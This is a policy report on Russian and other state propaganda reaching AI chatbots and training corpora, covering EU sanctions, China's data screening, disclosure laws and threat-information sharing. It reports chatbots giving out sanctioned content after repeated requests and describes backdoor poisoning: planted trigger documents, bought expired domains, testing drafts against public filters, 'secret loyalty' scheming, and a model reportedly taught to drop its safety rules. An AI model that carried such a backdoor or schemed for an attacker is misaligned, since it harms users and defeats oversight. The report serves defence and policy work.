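In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU adopted a ban under which "operators" may not broadcast any content from listed Russian outlets, or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to its broadcast. American courts would probably have rejected such a ban. RT France challenged the EU ban and lost that July. According to Protothema's *EU Court upholds suspension of RT operation* (2022), the judges relied mainly on the ban being temporary. The EU has since added more outlets. DFRLab counted at least 17 entities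 and 69 individuals under sanctions by March 2026.

Officials have interpreted the ban very broadly from the start. In an email to online platforms that month, the European Commission (2022) said that because search engines help people find content by crawling and indexing it, they had to remove RT and Sputnik from results shown to users in the EU, including links and short text descriptions. The Commission described this as an informal position that didn't bind it. In its published FAQ, the Commission extends the ban to hosting and caching services and to new websites used to get around it. Journalists may still quote extracts to inform their readers objectively.

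In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, confirmed much of this approach in *Case C-67/25* (2026). The case concerned three people in Germany whom prosecutors accuse of posting RT videos on a website funded by donations. The judges defined an operator as anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making the content available to the public, regardless of whether the operator earns money from it, how much of it there is or how long it stays online. An AI company therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that its chatbot is free or seldom quotes RT.

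### Does the ban reach chatbots?

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked chatbots for news from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok provided headlines, links, detailed summaries and word-for-word excerpts, and didn't always mention the sanctions, according to The Insider. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that they sometimes provided this content even after finding web pages that explicitly described the outlets as sanctioned. Gemini and Vibe, the chatbot from the French company Mistral, refused at first but provided content after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which RSF takes as proof that complying with the sanctions is technically possible.

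RSF asked for the banned material directly, so its test shows what a determined user can get rather than what most people see. Web traffic gives some idea of the wider effect. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. That is few for services with hundreds of millions of users, though the count leaves out people who read an answer without clicking a link.

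A chatbot that gives someone in France RT's headlines, links and excerpts is doing much the same thing that the Commission told search engines to stop doing. The company behind it probably counts as an operator under the court's definition, but neither the judgment nor the FAQ mentions chatbots. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked the Commission to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbot answers. The Commission updated the FAQ in July 2026 but did not clarify this. Answers that summarise an RT article in new words, or quote it in order to debunk it, are harder to classify than plain excerpts.

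RSF wants the Commission to take legal action over the other chatbots and to investigate whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks. It believes chatbots should be regulated like media platforms, according to Euronews' Russian edition. The investigation of OpenAI would fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act on August 31, 2026, and that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The company now has to assess and reduce risks and submit to independent audits. However, these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). This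 route therefore also covers retrieval rather than training.

Even for ordinary websites, enforcement has been poor. ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) tested access to 58 domains belonging to 26 sanctioned outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers failed to block access in 76% of the tests, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Sanctioned Russian media still accessible in EU* (2025). ISD put much of the blame on the Commission, which names the banned outlets but keeps no definitive list of their web addresses. A developer who wanted to remove sanctioned outlets from a corpus would also lack such a list.

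Copies of banned content are another weakness. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. The ban covers RT's content wherever it appears, but software that checks only the web address would miss the copy.

### Does the ban reach training?

A ban on broadcasting RT's content would probably not protect training data. The FAQ defines broadcasting as transmitting or distributing content "to an audience", and a developer who copies RT articles into a private corpus has no audience. It is also hard to describe what usually remains of an article in a trained model as RT's content.

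Memorised articles, such as the RT story that Llama 3.1 could complete, may be an exception. Anyone can download that model, so a prosecutor could argue that Meta had made the article available to the public. But a reader would need to know how the article begins to get the model to complete it, so people are unlikely to come across it this way.

Public corpora are at greater legal risk than private ones. Common Crawl and FineWeb let anyone download pages from Russian state outlets, and the FAQ applies the ban to hosting and caching services. A strict court could decide that offering such a corpus in the EU breaks the law, while a company that secretly trained on the same pages would be safe. That would be bad because researchers need public collections to measure state text in training data.

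The EU could close the gap by explicitly banning training on listed outlets. Developers would lose little English text, because few of the pages come from Russian state media. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because most leading developers train their models outside the EU. The rule would have to apply when they offered a finished model in the EU, and regulators would need a way to find out what was in its corpus.

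### China's screening of training sources

China regulates training text more directly. An early proposal, as CoinGeek described it, would have barred developers from using data with more than 5% "illegal and harmful information" or material that the government censors on the Chinese internet. Developers would also have had to send the authorities a security report before launching a model to the public.

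The technical standard TC260-003, which followed in February 2024, kept the limit and applied it to each source of text. Developers check a source before collecting from it and check the collected text again before training. If more than 5% is unlawful or harmful in either check, they have to leave the source out. They also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus by hand, and at least 96% have to pass. Developers who use foreign text should combine it with domestic text. Officials can enforce these rules because they control whether a company may offer its model to the public.

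China's standard is the nearest working example of a state protecting a corpus from unwanted political text, and its main drawback is censorship. Its list of risks begins with inciting subversion of state power and includes damaging the country's image. An accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre could therefore count against a source, while a misleading article from Xinhua would not. The rules protect the Communist Party's position against challenges from foreign governments, exiled journalists and Chinese citizens alike. The censorship may also affect people abroad who use Chinese models. DeepSeek's strong slant towards Beijing is consistent with this, although post-training may explain much of it.

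A democracy could copy the procedure with a different definition of harmful text, but officials would still have to decide which political writing was unacceptable. The manual check would also catch very little of the text at issue. State-controlled outlets supply 0.18% of the pages in a recent English crawl, so a sample of 4,000 would include about seven of their pages. Even if inspectors rejected all seven, the corpus could still pass, because the procedure allows up to 160 bad items in the sample.

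It would be even less useful against a backdoor. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among the 3.15 billion in Olmo 3's web corpus, the chance that a sample of 4,000 included even one would be about 1 in 3,000. The limit on each source is more useful because it would exclude a website made up mostly of propaganda, though a newspaper with a few planted comments would pass easily.

### What the rules could stop

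**Bulk state publishing** is the easiest kind of influence to restrict, because officials know which outlets to list. Sanctions that covered AI training could remove from training data most of what RT and Sputnik publish on their own sites. They would miss text that has spread to other sites, like the official Chinese phrasing that Waight and colleagues found mostly on private websites. Sanctions also depend on foreign policy. The EU bans Russian outlets because of the war in Ukraine, and is unlikely to ban a friendly government's outlets because their articles might influence a model.

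**Seeding** is harder to stop because the publisher can keep moving to new sites. After the EU sanctioned the Pravda network's operator, DFRLab found that content from sanctioned outlets was still reaching readers through the network. The law already covers new sites that help an outlet get around the ban, so the main difficulty is finding them fast enough. In Israel's campaign, by contrast, an American firm runs the websites and discloses its client in its foreign-agent filings, so a US law against the sites would restrict an American publisher as well as American readers.

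**Backdoor poisoning** would be very hard to stop with export controls, import rules or sanctions. An attacker who hides a few hundred documents among billions won't use a sanctioned outlet's website, and officials can't blacklist a publisher they haven't identified. Rules on foreign suppliers might help if the attacker worked through a company that sells data to developers, because officials could identify the company and trace its contracts and customers.

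RSF and ISD make the strongest calls for tougher enforcement, and both focus on what chatbots show users. ISD wants AI companies to block Russian state sources or label them clearly, and to build a shared list of them. These measures are easier to justify than a ban on training on those sources, because regulators can check whether a chatbot shows a user in Paris an RT article, and the company can fix the problem without retraining its model.

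## Would disclosing training data expose foreign influence?

The disclosure rules now in force expose very little foreign influence. The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's European summaries don't name any website their crawlers visited. A fuller summary could show that the data includes a large state news site, but someone would have to search the data itself to find state text that has spread to other websites.

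Lawmakers required disclosure for other reasons. The EU mainly wanted to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The legislator who introduced California's law wanted consumers to be able to compare AI products.

### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it, even if the company is foreign or gives the model away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies fill in. The form covers all training, including post-training, but companies don't have to describe the pages an assistant retrieves while answering. The summaries can therefore omit the route by which chatbots most clearly pick up Russian propaganda.

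The form asks for more detail about some sources than others:

| Source of text | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | The name of each large dataset and a general description of the others |
| Archives licensed from publishers | Whether it has any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
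| Pages from its own crawlers | The crawlers' names, the dates, the kinds of site and a list of the top domains |

The list of domains would be the most useful part of the form for anyone looking for state media. Developers have to list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content they scraped from each. Small companies can stop at 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule when the form came out.

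The list doesn't have to show how much text came from each site, and developers can keep the mix of sources secret. They give the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, and the highest starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, who compares the published summaries, points out that GPT-5.5 falls in the same range as an open model with three billion parameters.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, and can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal questions on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according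 to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any summaries of their training data in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press. All three have since published some, though not for every model.

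OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers large public datasets in one sentence, which states that the training data includes text from Common Crawl but doesn't specify which of the archive's many crawls OpenAI used. Where the form asks for domain names, the summary gives kinds of site, such as patent repositories, "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A state news agency could fall under either of the last two descriptions. The summary lists GPTBot as the only crawler but gives a collection period that starts in March 2013, about ten years before OpenAI announced GPTBot. It doesn't explain whether some of the text came from another source or the dates refer to something other than crawling.

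Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl without specifying a version. In response to the question about domains, it gives another list of categories, including technical documentation and math sites, and adds that the data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which cover a large part of the web.

These answers are typical. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found 39 summaries in early August and graded 38 of them, mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. According to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl hadn't said which version. The lab used the grading method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content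 for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

The lab's running count, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lack one. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent now have them too, but DeepSeek's is among the lowest graded. This matters because Chinese developers' models are the most likely to give answers shaped by a foreign government's content rules.

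The AI Office is looking into whether the summaries comply, according to the same page. The missing list of domains is probably the easiest failure to prove, because the companies gave categories instead of the names requested on the form.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics concern where the datasets came from, what they contain and how the developer processed them. The law requires information about whole datasets. It doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so a researcher would learn no more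 from an entry such as "Common Crawl" than from OpenAI's European summary.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law would destroy its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found xAI unlikely to succeed on the arguments it had made so far, but, as Loring (2026) stresses, didn't rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It hadn't published a decision ten days later.

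The appeal matters for foreign influence because it may settle what kind of disclosure a state can demand. The law's supporters want the court to apply the Supreme Court's lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985) for requirements to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product. The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to the ingredient label on food. A list of crawled domains would fit the *Zauderer* description fairly well, but a report of how much foreign propaganda a corpus contains would fit it much less well, since people disagree about what counts as propaganda.

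### Would the summaries reveal the text?

Even if every developer filled in the EU form exactly as the Commission asked, whether the summary exposed foreign text would depend on where that text is.

**The English Pravda site** is the easiest case. DFRLab counted about 40,000 of its pages in Common Crawl, and most websites are small, so a site that supplied that many pages would almost certainly be in the top 10% of domains. But the form requires developers to list those domains only for pages their own crawlers collected. If the Pravda pages came from Common Crawl, the developer would need to name only the archive, however many pages it used.

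The rest of the network would be harder to spot. If the same 40,000 pages were spread evenly over its 88 websites, each would have about 450, and some might fall below the cut-off. The network also uses many subdomains, but the form counts these together with their parent site, which helps. A small developer's list of 1,000 names would probably omit the entire network.

**Scripted text on ordinary sites** wouldn't show up in a list of domains. Waight and colleagues found most of the official Chinese phrasing on such sites, including a machinery manufacturer's. That company might well be on the list, but its name wouldn't make anyone suspicious.

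**A backdoor of 250 documents** is harder still to expose. An attacker could plant each document on a different website, perhaps as a comment, so a complete list of domains would look normal. Even someone with the whole corpus would struggle to find the documents without knowing the trigger phrase. But if testers found a suspicious trigger in the finished model, they could search the corpus for it and would probably find the planted documents quickly.

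| What the developer discloses | English Pravda site | Scripted text on ordinary sites | 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's | No | No | No |
| The EU form, fully completed | Only if the developer's own crawler collected it | No | No |
| The Common Crawl versions used | Shows which pages were available | Shows which pages were available | Only with a known trigger, and only if they came from Common Crawl |
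| The full text of the corpus | Yes | Yes, by comparing wording | Only with a known trigger |

Developers could easily improve their disclosures by naming the Common Crawl versions they used. Anyone can look up a site in the archive's index, as DFRLab did for Pravda, or download the text and compare its wording with known state articles. That would show the most state text a developer could have taken from the archive, though not how much remained after filtering. The Olmo team has published this information about its own corpus. Competitors would learn little from it, because the archive is public and the large developers are already known to use it.

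### What outsiders can do with an open corpus

Nearly all measurements of state text in training data come from collections that anyone can download. Li and colleagues relied on FineWeb, Waight and colleagues on CulturaX, and Graf and colleagues on the filters behind Olmo 3. The Allen Institute also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that finds passages in its corpus that match a model's answer.

Open data also lets researchers compare a model's opinions with those in its training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) did this for three models whose corpora barely overlap, including Olmo 3. The researchers drew random samples of up to half a million documents from each corpus and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned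 left and 2.2% leaned right. The positions in the text correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection.

Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the opinions. The labeling method also found only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles. But researchers can check these weaknesses and improve the method because the data is public. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the method on GPT-6 Astra's training data.

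Random samples are good for measuring bulk state publishing. If 0.18% of the pages came from state-controlled outlets, as in a recent English crawl, a sample of 474,000 pages would contain about 850 such pages, enough to estimate the total and read many of the articles. But the same sample would have only about a 4% chance of including any of 250 documents planted in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

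The developers of open models also write much better summaries. The Trinity lab gives its top grades to Pleias, a French company, and Apertus, a Swiss public project. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Still, the leading companies are unlikely to be required to be fully open, because they would have to republish licensed archives and other people's copyrighted pages.

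### Trade secrets and copyright

xAI's main objection to California's law is that competitors would get "a roadmap" for how it trains its models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. The company says its datasets are valuable precisely because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

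This concern has some merit, because finding a good mix of topics takes many experiments, and a competitor who could copy a commercial developer's mix would save a lot of money. But neither law requires developers to disclose the mix, and the EU form explicitly says they needn't. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI's claim too abstract, because the company had to show that the information it would disclose qualified as a trade secret. The names of large public websites are unlikely to qualify. A developer would have a better case for withholding the name of a small specialist site that its competitors had overlooked, and a published list could omit such a site without hiding any state broadcaster.

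Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because a list of domains would show publishers whom to sue and give them some of the evidence. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the Trinity lab found nothing about the scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. The usual reply, which is fair as a matter of law, is that the EU rule exists to help rights holders, so companies can't use this as a reason to ignore it. But the link with copyright makes propaganda harder to find, because it gives developers a strong reason to hide the information that would show which state outlets they used.

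Some disclosure proposals would require records that don't exist. AB 412, a separate California bill, would make developers identify the registered copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that this is practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against. A list of domains doesn't have that problem, since a crawler needs each page's address to fetch it.

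### Would disclosure help attackers?

An attacker could also use a detailed description of a corpus. Some image datasets consist of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. Carlini and colleagues, who studied dataset poisoning, found that in 2022, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two such datasets. Text corpora usually contain saved copies, so buying a domain later wouldn't change what a developer already has, though it could affect the next crawl.

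Publishing data filters may help an attacker more than publishing data sources. Graf and colleagues could estimate how likely a planted comment was to survive curation because Olmo 3's filters are public. An attacker could run drafts through the same filters and post only the ones that passed.

Secrecy offers limited protection, though. An attacker can already practise on the published filters of Olmo 3 or FineWeb, and commercial filters probably reject much of the same spam. The Pravda network's operators have got their pages into Common Crawl without knowing what any particular developer does with them. Graf and colleagues also used what they learned to suggest defences.

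The risk of disclosure depends on which details are published. Telling the public that a corpus includes Wikipedia and RT gives an attacker almost no help, but revealing exact filter thresholds and the dates of future crawls could help considerably. A sensible rule would require developers to publish the sources they have already used and let them show the filter settings only to auditors. Whether to publish a blocklist is harder to judge. Outsiders could spot wrongly blocked newspapers, but propagandists could also see which of their sites to replace.

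### Access for auditors

A confidential audit could avoid most of these problems. The auditor would bring a list of state outlets' domains and a large collection of known state articles, and compare both with the corpus on the developer's own computers. Such collections already exist, including the one Waight and colleagues used for Chinese. The auditor would publish totals for each outlet and language, but not the text or the full list of sources. The totals should cover the text that remains after curation and count every time the model trained on it, because developers sometimes repeat documents in small languages.

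The AI Office already has some of the powers it would need to audit training data for state text. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. But according to the Commission's notice, the office won't check whether a developer used specific content when it supervises the summaries. An audit would therefore need at least a change of policy, and perhaps a new legal basis.

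It would also need clear rules about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. A developer that could veto the results might allow only flattering ones. The auditor should be guaranteed the right to publish the totals, with a short period for the developer to point out errors.

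### A search service for researchers

Developers could instead let approved researchers query the corpus by submitting a domain or a passage and getting back the number of matching documents. Researchers could then make the many small checks that an annual audit would miss, such as whether pages from a newly discovered seeding site had entered a Khmer or Belarusian corpus.

The Commission already recommends something similar for copyright. It asks developers to voluntarily tell people with a legitimate interest, including rights holders, whether they trained on protected works from a particular domain. RT owns its articles, so it would have a clearer claim to an answer than a researcher studying RT. Extending the recommendation to accredited researchers and making it compulsory would give those researchers a basic version of the service.

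The main danger is that an attacker could pose as a researcher and check whether planted text had entered the training data. To reduce this risk, developers could require registration, delay answers until after a model's release and round the numbers. But rounding would make the service less useful against small attacks. A service that reported every count below 1,000 as zero would still reveal 40,000 Pravda pages but not 250 documents containing a trigger phrase.

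### Explaining how sources were screened

The least intrusive option is to ask developers how they handled text from state sources. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that current laws reveal some of what is in a dataset but hide the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For example, the EU form's question about removing illegal content excludes how developers select data, so a company can leave out any decision about state-controlled media.

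Some companies already volunteer information of this kind. OpenAI says it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when it excludes websites. Tilde has said it blocked sanctioned Russian outlets and the Pravda network. These disclosures are useful to customers and reveal little that would help a competitor. A ministry choosing a chatbot for schools could ask every supplier the same questions and write the answers into the contract without waiting for a new law.

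A legal requirement would be harder to defend in the United States. A California law made social media companies report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation and foreign political interference. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that those reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give their opinions on controversial subjects. A law that required AI developers to disclose how they screen out foreign propaganda could fail for the same reason, though a requirement to disclose only which published blocklists they use would have a better chance.

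Narrow questions would also produce better answers. When asked how it removes illegal content, Anthropic replied that it uses measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", which could describe almost any developer. A company would find it much harder to be vague if asked which list of state outlets it used, on what date, and how many pages it removed in each language. An auditor with access to the corpus could check all three answers.

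## What threat information could AI companies and governments share?

A developer that wants to filter out state outlets needs someone to identify them first, and few developers employ people who track propaganda campaigns. Investigators, governments and other AI companies could help by sharing lists of websites, fingerprints of copied text, suspected backdoor triggers and early warnings of new campaigns. They could publish most of the lists and fingerprints, but would need a private channel for triggers. The US government has planned one for AI since July 2025, but it doesn't appear to have opened. The government has also closed or cut several offices that identified foreign influence campaigns.

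### What would be worth sharing

Lists of websites are the easiest threat information to produce and use. CheckFirst already publishes data on the Pravda network's sites, and ISD wants AI companies to build a shared list of Russian state sources. Developers also need to know who runs each site, what evidence supports that, and when that operator took over, so that they don't block the wrong sites or content from the wrong years.

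Fingerprints help with copies on sites that no list includes. One common method breaks an article into overlapping five-word sequences, turns each sequence into a number with a fixed formula, and keeps only the smallest number. Repeating this with 128 different formulas gives a fingerprint of 128 numbers. For any one formula, the chance that two texts produce the same number is:

P(match) = distinct sequences in both texts ÷ distinct sequences in either text

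If 64 of the 128 numbers match, the texts probably share about half their sequences. Companies can compare fingerprints without handing over the documents, which avoids some copyright problems and reveals little about anyone's corpus. Social media companies have shared fingerprints of terrorist images and videos for years.

A 300-word article pasted into a 3,000-word page accounts for only about 10% of the page's sequences, so developers would do better to fingerprint paragraphs than whole pages. They would also have to use the same formulas and clean the text the same way.

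A trigger phrase that one company finds probably matters to the others, because they crawl many of the same pages. Each could search its own corpus for the phrase and test its models with it. But a search won't expose every backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes one that needs two conditions at once, such as signs of American code plus a particular company's name. It also cites research in which a model learned a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data.

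An early warning is useful because pages are much easier to remove before pretraining than afterwards. The French agency VIGINUM found the Pravda network in 2023 and published its report in 2024. A private warning before publication could have helped any developer that was assembling a corpus at the time.

| Information | What a developer would do with it | Main use | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
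| Website list | Drop or review the pages | Bulk state publishing, known seeding sites | Operators see which sites to replace |
| Text fingerprints | Find copies elsewhere | Reprints, repeated comments | Operators reword the text |
| Suspected trigger | Search the corpus and test the model | Backdoors | Anyone can activate the backdoor |
| Warning of a campaign | Delay or check new pages | New seeding sites | Operators learn that someone is watching |

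### How an information-sharing centre works

American companies in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare already exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). If a bank receives a new kind of malicious email, it can send the attachment's fingerprint and the sender's address to the finance center, whose analysts check the report, remove the bank's name and alert the other members. Those members can then block the email before it reaches their staff. Government agencies can add what they know, and everyone labels their reports to show how widely others may share them.

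A centre for AI could handle planted text in much the same way. If a developer found the same odd phrase in comments on 300 unrelated websites, analysts could ask other members whether they had seen it. The work would be slower and less certain than blocking malicious email. A bank needs a warning within hours, while a developer may have months before its next large training run. A bank also usually learns whether an attack succeeded, whereas a developer will seldom know whether the planted comments it removed would have changed the model.

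### The unfinished American centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), run by the Department of Homeland Security with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. It was meant to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. That wording could cover poisoned training data, but the plan mainly addresses hackers attacking the AI systems that infrastructure operators use.

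In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that the proposal was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. CISA is the part of DHS that works with infrastructure companies. He gave no launch date and said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies were already doing.

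The administration has since created two other bodies. Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026, collects and checks reports of software flaws found by AI systems, and helps get the flaws fixed. The White House (2026) announcement doesn't mention training data or influence campaigns. Gold Eagle's procedures would be poorly suited to these threats, because it sends selected reports to a platform where software vendors arrange repairs. A propaganda site in Common Crawl has no vendor to repair it, and dozens of developers may already have copied its pages.

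In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that members have set up subcommittees on infrastructure, incident reporting and law enforcement, and that in November they discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

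Those standards could cover poisoned data if they define an incident broadly enough. A developer that found a working backdoor would clearly have something to report. One that deleted 300 suspicious pages before training might not, although its report would be more useful to other developers because they could still act on it with little effort. CISA, which has the most experience running such exchanges, isn't part of the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

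### What the largest developers already exchange

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are unique to the most advanced models (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

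A planted backdoor is a vulnerability, so the agreement probably covers poisoned data, though Meserole's testimony doesn't mention poisoning. The agreement less clearly covers newly discovered propaganda sites, because they can affect a small university model as easily as an advanced one.

Meserole spent much more time on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on large numbers of answers from another company's model, against that company's terms. The copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Developers could warn one another about the accounts and patterns of questions involved, and have a strong commercial reason to, because any of their models could be copied next. They have less reason to report propaganda in their training data, because it seldom drives customers away and admitting to it could embarrass them.

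Google could share some threat information internally. Its threat analysts, who track influence operations such as Glassbridge, pass lessons to engineers at Google DeepMind, according to Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*. Joyce, who heads the threat team, also recommended more transparency about training datasets to protect against attacks on AI supply chains. She didn't say whether her team's lists of influence sites reach the people who build Google's training data, but Congress could ask.

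### Does propaganda need a secret channel?

Of the proposals that deal with poisoned models, Banerjee and Aarne's makes the most detailed case for an AI-ISAC. They want DHS to set it up so that leading developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence. They also recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison advanced models, voluntary security standards, and new government research programmes.

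They rank three ways an attacker might manipulate a model. They worry least about systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, because it shows up consistently and testers can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive subjects. They worry more about backdoors, and most about a "secret loyalty", in which a future model would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger.

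This is broadly right about English, where several tests for political bias already exist, but bias is easier to miss in languages that have few such tests. Even after developers detect bias, it can be hard to fix. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples, that post-training often leaves subtle patterns behind, and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

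Their ranking is still a good guide to what a confidential centre should handle. Researchers can publish tests for bias, and the results will be more credible if anyone can repeat them. Details of backdoors need to stay secret until developers have fixed the affected models.

Banerjee and Aarne cite one apparent case of an outsider poisoning a model in public use. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1 reportedly learned from it to drop its safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so this isn't independent confirmation. Other developers collect code from the same repositories, and a working centre could have told them which files to check.

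Organisations disagree about whether this requires a new institution. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, because building on established relationships is faster. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center, where analysts from several agencies would usually work on the same information. The Forum's channel may be good enough for sharing triggers among its six members, but it can't supply government intelligence or give non-members access on its own.

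### Legal protection for candid exchanges

Companies are more willing to discuss their weaknesses if nobody can use what they say against them. The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies that meet its conditions from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts what they tell the government from disclosure under public records laws.

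The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but it lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The latest extension runs only until December 11, 2026, so company lawyers can hardly recommend a long-term exchange that depends on the act.

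Even if the act were permanent, it might not cover sharing information about propaganda. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes anything the First Amendment protects. Information about a backdoor trigger would probably qualify, since it describes an attempt to compromise a computer system. A list of websites that publish a government's opinions probably wouldn't. The act would be least likely to cover a list of sites that an American firm runs for a foreign client, like Clock Tower X's sites for Israel.

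Whether the act covers a report also depends on the route the report takes. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns companies not to assume that the act covers reports to Gold Eagle, because part of the system runs through a university. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests that contracts could fill some gaps. An AI-ISAC would face the same problem unless Congress or the ISAC's founders settled in advance whether reports to it were covered.

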